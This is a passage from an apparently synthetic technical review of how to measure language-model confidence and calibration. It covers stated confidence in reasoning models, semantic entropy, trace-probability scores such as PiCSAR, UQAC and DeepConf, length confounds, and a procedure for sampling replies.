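*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base systems. After answering, each model chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, with almost the same accuracy.

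Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have figures in the tables that are identical to the third decimal place, probably because one set was copied by mistake. Without that set, the count would be 27 of 30, which hardly weakens the conclusion.

One line of research measures answer-token probabilities and the other measures stated confidence. The model states its confidence in separate text, which it can base on signs of doubt in the trace. For example, it can write "Canberra" with a probability of 0.99 and then state a confidence of 65% because it considered Sydney earlier in the trace. The baselines also differ, since Welch and colleagues compared reasoning with direct answers, while the non-reasoning models in the other study also worked step by step, but more linearly.

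To test what in the trace improved the confidence estimates, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove the alternatives and reversals from a reasoning model's traces, leaving a straight argument for the same answer. On TriviaQA, the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and the AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. When non-reasoning models were given three examples of exploratory reasoning in their prompt, their calibration improved, and in one case the ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. They also cut traces at each tenth of their length and asked the models for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' stated confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on.

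More reasoning doesn't always help. Adding "Wait" to make the models continue brought no reliable gain. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports better calibration on tests that require a lot of reasoning but less consistent gains on factual tests, where small models fine-tuned on reasoning traces were often worse than ordinary assistants.

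*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the ECE of OpenAI's o3-mini by 7 percentage points and that of a Claude model by 2. These figures cover only questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. More reasoning therefore raised the models' stated confidence in these wrong answers, but the result does not show that it worsened their calibration overall.

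It is also unclear how far stated confidence measures the chance that an answer is right. Kumaran gave four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120B, the test in which a model may keep its answer or replace it with "I don't know". As in the non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. What stated confidence measures also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right.

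### Good ranking with poor calibration, and the reverse

A measure can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the traces, calibration on TriviaQA got worse (ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.109), but ranking improved (AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837). The model's stated confidence was then almost always 95% or 65%. Its answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong, so the two values separated right answers from wrong ones well, even though 65% was far too high.

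On MathVista, by contrast, the answer-token probability of the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B had an ECE of 0.189, slightly better than the 0.214 for direct answers from the ordinary version. But its prediction rejection ratio was 0.011, down from 0.432, so the probability had become almost useless for finding wrong answers. A measure that is always close to 1 has an ECE of about one minus the accuracy, which is 0.197 here. The ECE improved because the model got more answers right.

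With prompted reasoning, agreement between samples also did better on calibration than on ranking. Its ECE fell in all 16 pairings of model and dataset, including those with the pet photographs, where its ranking got worse. In theory, though, reasoning can break this kind of calibration.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compares four ways of turning the same token log-probabilities into a confidence score. All four rank the answers in the same order, so they had the same rank correlation with correctness, 0.166. But they compressed the scores into different ranges, which affects calibration.

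For the same reason, poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor ranking. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps confidence to observed accuracy with a curve that never decreases, and often needed only about 50 answers already marked right or wrong. Such a curve can lower an inflated 0.99 to a realistic 0.80, but it can't move a right answer above a wrong one that had a higher score. A good ranking is enough for someone who has time to check only the 100 least reliable answers out of 1,000. Calibration is also necessary if someone wants to act only on answers that have at least a 95% chance of being right.

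## Estimating certainty from one reply or from many

Sampling many replies to the same prompt gives a direct estimate of a model's answer distribution, but generating ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate certainty from the token probabilities of a single reply. Some of these scores help separate right answers from wrong ones, though partly because they reflect the length of the reply or the difficulty of the question.

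### Agreement and semantic entropy

If 8 of 10 replies give the same answer, the agreement rate is 0.8. For $n$ independent replies and an observed share $\hat p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which is about 0.13 here. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.94, so ten replies can't distinguish a model that is nearly certain from one that gives its favourite answer half the time. Getting the standard error down to 0.05 would take 64 replies.

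The formula fails when all the replies agree, because it gives an error of zero. A model that gives an answer 74% of the time will give it in all ten replies in about 5% of ten-reply tests. Small samples also inflate the agreement rate, because it is the share of whichever answer was most common in the sample. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the larger share averages 0.62 in samples of ten replies and 0.56 in samples of fifty.

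The agreement rate ignores how the remaining replies are distributed, but semantic entropy takes their distribution into account. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) credits the measure to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and a journal version to Farquhar and colleagues (2024). Software samples replies, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. In *HalluScan* (2026), the probability of each group is its share of the replies. Ten replies split eight and two have an entropy of 0.72 bits, while ten split eight, one and one have an entropy of 0.92 bits, although the agreement rate is 0.8 in both cases.

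A second model checks whether two replies imply each other and, if they do, puts them in the same group. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group. "Paris" implies "France" but not the reverse, so those two go in separate groups. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that compares each new reply with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The paper also warns that semantic entropy can be unreliable when it is calculated from the probabilities of token sequences, because small changes to the model can shift those probabilities a lot. Counting the replies in each group avoids that problem and requires only their text.

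The number of replies also limits the measured entropy. Ten replies can't give more than 3.32 bits, even if the model has 100 equally likely answers and a true entropy of 6.64 bits. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) therefore treats semantic entropy as an unknown quantity to estimate, and adds replies until the estimate is good enough. If the model makes the same error every time, the agreement rate is 1 and the entropy is 0, so adding replies won't reveal the error.

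### The joint probability of a trace and its answer

Agreement discards everything in a reply except its answer. PiCSAR, the method by Leang and colleagues, scores the trace and the answer together:

$$\text{score} = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, r, e)$$

Here $e$ is an added instruction to output the final answer. The method scores each reply separately, but it uses the scores to choose among several, so it still requires sampling.

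A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek gave six replies to each question in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. It scored 61.1% when PiCSAR chose the reply and 47.8% when the most common answer was used. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems. On the easier GSM8K, the most common answer did slightly better (89.5% against 88.2%). Choosing the most common of six answers was also a weak baseline in some tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored below a single greedy reply on two sets of science and theorem questions.

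The answer term may have little to do with the certainty of the model that wrote the reply. When Leang and colleagues had other models, some much smaller, calculate this term, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that it measures how well the reasoning supports the answer. It might also measure how plainly the reasoning states the answer, which any competent model could detect.

### An approximate sum over traces

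Li and colleagues designed UQAC to approximate the answer distribution $p(a \mid x)$ from a single reply. UQAC starts from the answer tokens and uses attention weights to find up to three earlier tokens that contributed most to them. It repeats the search from those tokens until it reaches the prompt, then keeps up to ten of the tokens it found that are most similar to the answer. It then swaps one kept token at a time for any alternative with a probability above 0.01, and adds up the joint probabilities of the answer and the kept tokens, a sum of about seven terms on average.

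All seven terms are small variations on one trace. In the question about the actress, this method could replace "Mia" with "Robin", but it wouldn't have the model write the different reply that would follow. The method therefore misses most of the traces that make the answer distribution differ from the answer-token probability.

Li and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH and BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the AUROC, which measures ranking, followed by the expected calibration error (ECE).

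| Measure | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.607 / 0.484 | 0.739 / 0.437 | 0.661 / 0.381 |
| Probability of the whole reply | 0.667 / 0.500 | 0.790 / 0.500 | 0.636 / 0.453 |
| Agreement among five replies | 0.664 / 0.289 | 0.795 / 0.158 | 0.795 / 0.316 |
| UQAC | 0.613 / 0.336 | 0.695 / 0.258 | 0.667 / 0.242 |

UQAC had a much lower ECE than the answer-token probability but ranked answers no better, and on MATH it ranked them worse. The researchers had balanced each test so that half the answers were right. In such a test, a measure that always returned 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, so UQAC's advantage may come largely from giving lower numbers. The probability of the whole reply shows the opposite extreme. It was practically zero for every reply on the two mathematics sets, hence the ECE of 0.500, yet it ranked answers about as well as agreement did.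 Li and colleagues attribute this to length, because wrong answers tended to come with longer replies. (The AUROC for agreement is identical on MATH and BBH, down to its margin of error, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.)

*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) independently tested UQAC on mathematics and causal reasoning with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. UQAC's ECE ranged from 6.4% to 13.4%, compared with 19% to 21% for the final-answer probability. UQAC also beat agreement among repeated replies in all four tests, but the paper reports a temperature of 0 for all runs. Repeated replies should then be nearly identical, which would make their agreement meaningless.

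Their own method keeps a running average of confidence over the reasoning steps, so that low confidence in early steps still affects the final figure. The average after step $i$ is $p_i = \delta q_i + (1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$, where $q_i$ is the confidence at that step. The method had the lowest ECE in three of the four tests. The best values of $\delta$ were usually between 0.2 and 0.6. At $\delta = 0.4$, the first of ten steps has a weight of only 1% in the final figure.

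### Token confidence along the trace

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced DeepConf, which uses the model's probabilities at every position in the trace. The token confidence at position $t$ is the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens there:

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t^{(j)}$$

The score is higher when the distribution is more concentrated, because the unlikely candidates then have very negative logarithms. For the three capitals in the earlier example, the score is 1.41 when their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and 2.14 when they are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The score has no upper limit and doesn't depend on which token the model picks.

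DeepConf averages these values over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and scores each trace by its lowest average. Software can drop low-scoring traces before a vote or weight each trace's vote by its score. It can also stop a trace early if the average falls below a threshold set from a few complete traces.

Other methods concentrate on particular tokens. *CER* (Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) uses the probabilities of intermediate results, such as the numbers in a calculation, and gives later results more weight. Its reported accuracy gains are up to 7.4% in mathematics and 5.8% on open questions. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence by averaging over the least probable tenth of a trace's tokens. High confidence didn't guarantee good reasoning. In Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, 79.3% of the most confident tenth of traces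 had right answers, but a judge model gave their reasoning only 69.7 points out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most confident half.

### Trace length and question difficulty

Long traces are more often wrong, so a confidence score that falls with length will look informative even if it carries no information beyond length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether this is true of DeepConf's score. She used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to sample 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH500 (competition mathematics) and 300 from GSM8K. She calculated the AUROC within each problem, comparing right traces only with wrong ones for the same problem. To remove the effect of length, she fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of the length and used only the residuals.

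| Score | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Trained score based on fluctuations | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | | 0.636 | |

Once length was removed, DeepConf's score was no better than chance. The comparison could use only problems with both right and wrong answers, and MATH500 had just 31. Its 95% interval runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The interval for GSM8K is narrower, from 0.463 to 0.575.

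Longer traces tend to have lower minimums because they contain more stretches where confidence could dip. If each stretch has a 10% chance of dipping below some level, a trace with four independent stretches has a 34% chance of doing so at least once. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly remove such dips if confidence varied independently from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly, so some dips remain. Mallappa checked this within single traces from MATH500. The lowest 2,048-token average fell by 0.74 as the part she scored grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when she shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the drift but keeps the values.

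Filtering traces by confidence before the vote brought no consistent gain either, but on MATH500 it could have added at most 0.5 percentage points. The plain vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and none of the 16 traces was right on 7.5%. Sampling fewer traces was a better way to save computation than stopping unconfident ones. With half the computation, it reached 90.0% on MATH500, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

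Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, had reached a more favourable conclusion in May with the same model and the same formula for token confidence. They trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on up to 2,048 confidence values from the end of each trace, with labels for right and wrong answers, rather than reducing the curve to its lowest average. On GSM8K, MATH and science questions from MMLU, NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than a plain average did. The last part of the trace was the most informative.

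The two studies differ in more than the use of training. Liu and colleagues didn't compare NeuralConf with length alone, and although they mask the padding on shorter traces, the network may still get some information about length. They also appear to calculate the AUROC over traces from all test questions together, so a score can do well just by being higher on easy questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of its traces right on one question and 10% on another. A score that was the same for every trace of a question, but higher for the easier question, would have an AUROC of 0.90 over both questions and 0.50 within each.

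Recognising hard questions helps someone decide which answers to check, but it can't help them choose between two replies to the same question. This may be why NeuralConf improved voting so little, from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each set had 300 test questions, so the largest gain is about two questions.

The results are compatible. Mallappa's trained score kept an AUROC of 0.601 (interval 0.543 to 0.657) on GSM8K after she removed the effect of length, so the curve can hold some information that its lowest average misses. Measuring how much of it NeuralConf recovers would require testing within questions and controlling for length. Both studies rely mainly on one small model, whereas DeepConf's reported gains came from much larger models on harder problems.

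A trained score can also help decide when one reply is enough. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score a finished trace, and sampled more replies only if the score suggested the answer was wrong. The network's inputs included probabilities, wording and length. Across five models and four multiple-choice sets, this method used 71.7% fewer tokens than always sampling many replies, and accuracy fell by 0.41 percentage points on average. The researchers chose the threshold separately for each question set, which requires questions with known answers.

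### What access each method requires

Someone who runs an open-weight model can use any of these methods. Mallappa generated her 22 million tokens in 84 minutes on one graphics card and recorded the 20 most likely tokens at every position. A company that offers a model as a service decides which of these data users receive.

| Method | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Agreement, or semantic entropy from counts | The text of several replies |
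| PiCSAR | The probability of every token in the trace and answer |
| DeepConf and NeuralConf | The probabilities of the top candidates at every position in the trace |
| UQAC | Token probabilities, attention weights and internal vectors |

Access to token probabilities can differ between models from the same company, as it did for GPT-4o and o1-preview in the two-turn experiments. Even if the service returns probabilities for the visible answer, they depend on a hidden trace that the user can't read, edit or resample from. Sampling complete replies still works, because the model writes a new hidden trace each time.

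A service may also report probabilities from before or after it applies the temperature setting. In the example with the three capitals, it might report 0.665 for "Canberra" while the model, at a temperature of 0.5, picks it 86.7% of the time. If this isn't documented, a user can send the same short prompt at two temperatures and compare the figures for the first token. If they barely change, they come from before the temperature was applied. The user can then divide the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by the temperature to get the logarithm of the ratio that the sampler used, unless another setting has excluded one of the tokens.

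### Why identical requests can give different probabilities

Even with the same prompt and settings, a service may return slightly different probabilities. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can depend on how many other people are using the service, and it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers to compute the logits. When precision is limited, a different order can round to a different total. In a format with eight significant binary digits, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Hardware usually keeps running totals at higher precision, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

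Numerical differences between runs usually have a small direct effect on token probabilities. If the gap between the logits of two tokens changes by 0.02, a probability of 0.500 becomes 0.505 and a probability of 0.990 hardly moves. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then takes a different token, and the rest of the reply may lead to a different answer. A temperature of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee identical replies. Scoring a fixed text several times shows how much of the variation is numerical, since no sampling is involved.

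### A procedure for measuring certainty

Any measurement of certainty needs a starting point, which determines what the result means.

| Held fixed | What to sample | What the shares of answers estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | Complete replies in new conversations | How often the model gives each answer to the question |
| The whole conversation | The next reply, with all earlier turns in the context | How often it would give each answer at this point, after everything the user and model have written |
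| The conversation and a finished trace | Only the answer | How consistently it draws the same answer from that trace |

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, three different starting points might give "Canberra" shares of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.99, so a reported share means little without its starting point.

The evaluator samples each reply from the chosen point in a separate copy of the context, because an earlier answer in the context would influence the next one. The temperature and other settings should match those in normal use. With twenty replies, the standard error of an answer's estimated probability is at most 0.11, which is enough to find very uncertain answers but not to distinguish a probability of 0.85 from one of 0.95.

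The next step is to group the answers by meaning, using a parser for numbers and option letters and the two-way implication check for free text. Refusals and unreadable replies need their own group, since leaving them out would inflate the agreement rate. Checking some of the groups by hand can catch parsing errors.

To relate the shares to accuracy, the evaluator repeats the procedure on questions of the same kind with known answers, asked at the same point in similar conversations. This check should use as many replies per question as the application will. Suppose a model gives its top answer 80% of the time on every question, and that answer is right on 80% of the questions. With ten replies per question, all ten will agree on about 11% of the questions. Those answers are right only 80% of the time, so the model looks overconfident by 20 points on these questions, although its underlying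 answer probabilities are calibrated. A correction fitted to ten replies per question accounts for this sampling noise, but it would be wrong for fifty.
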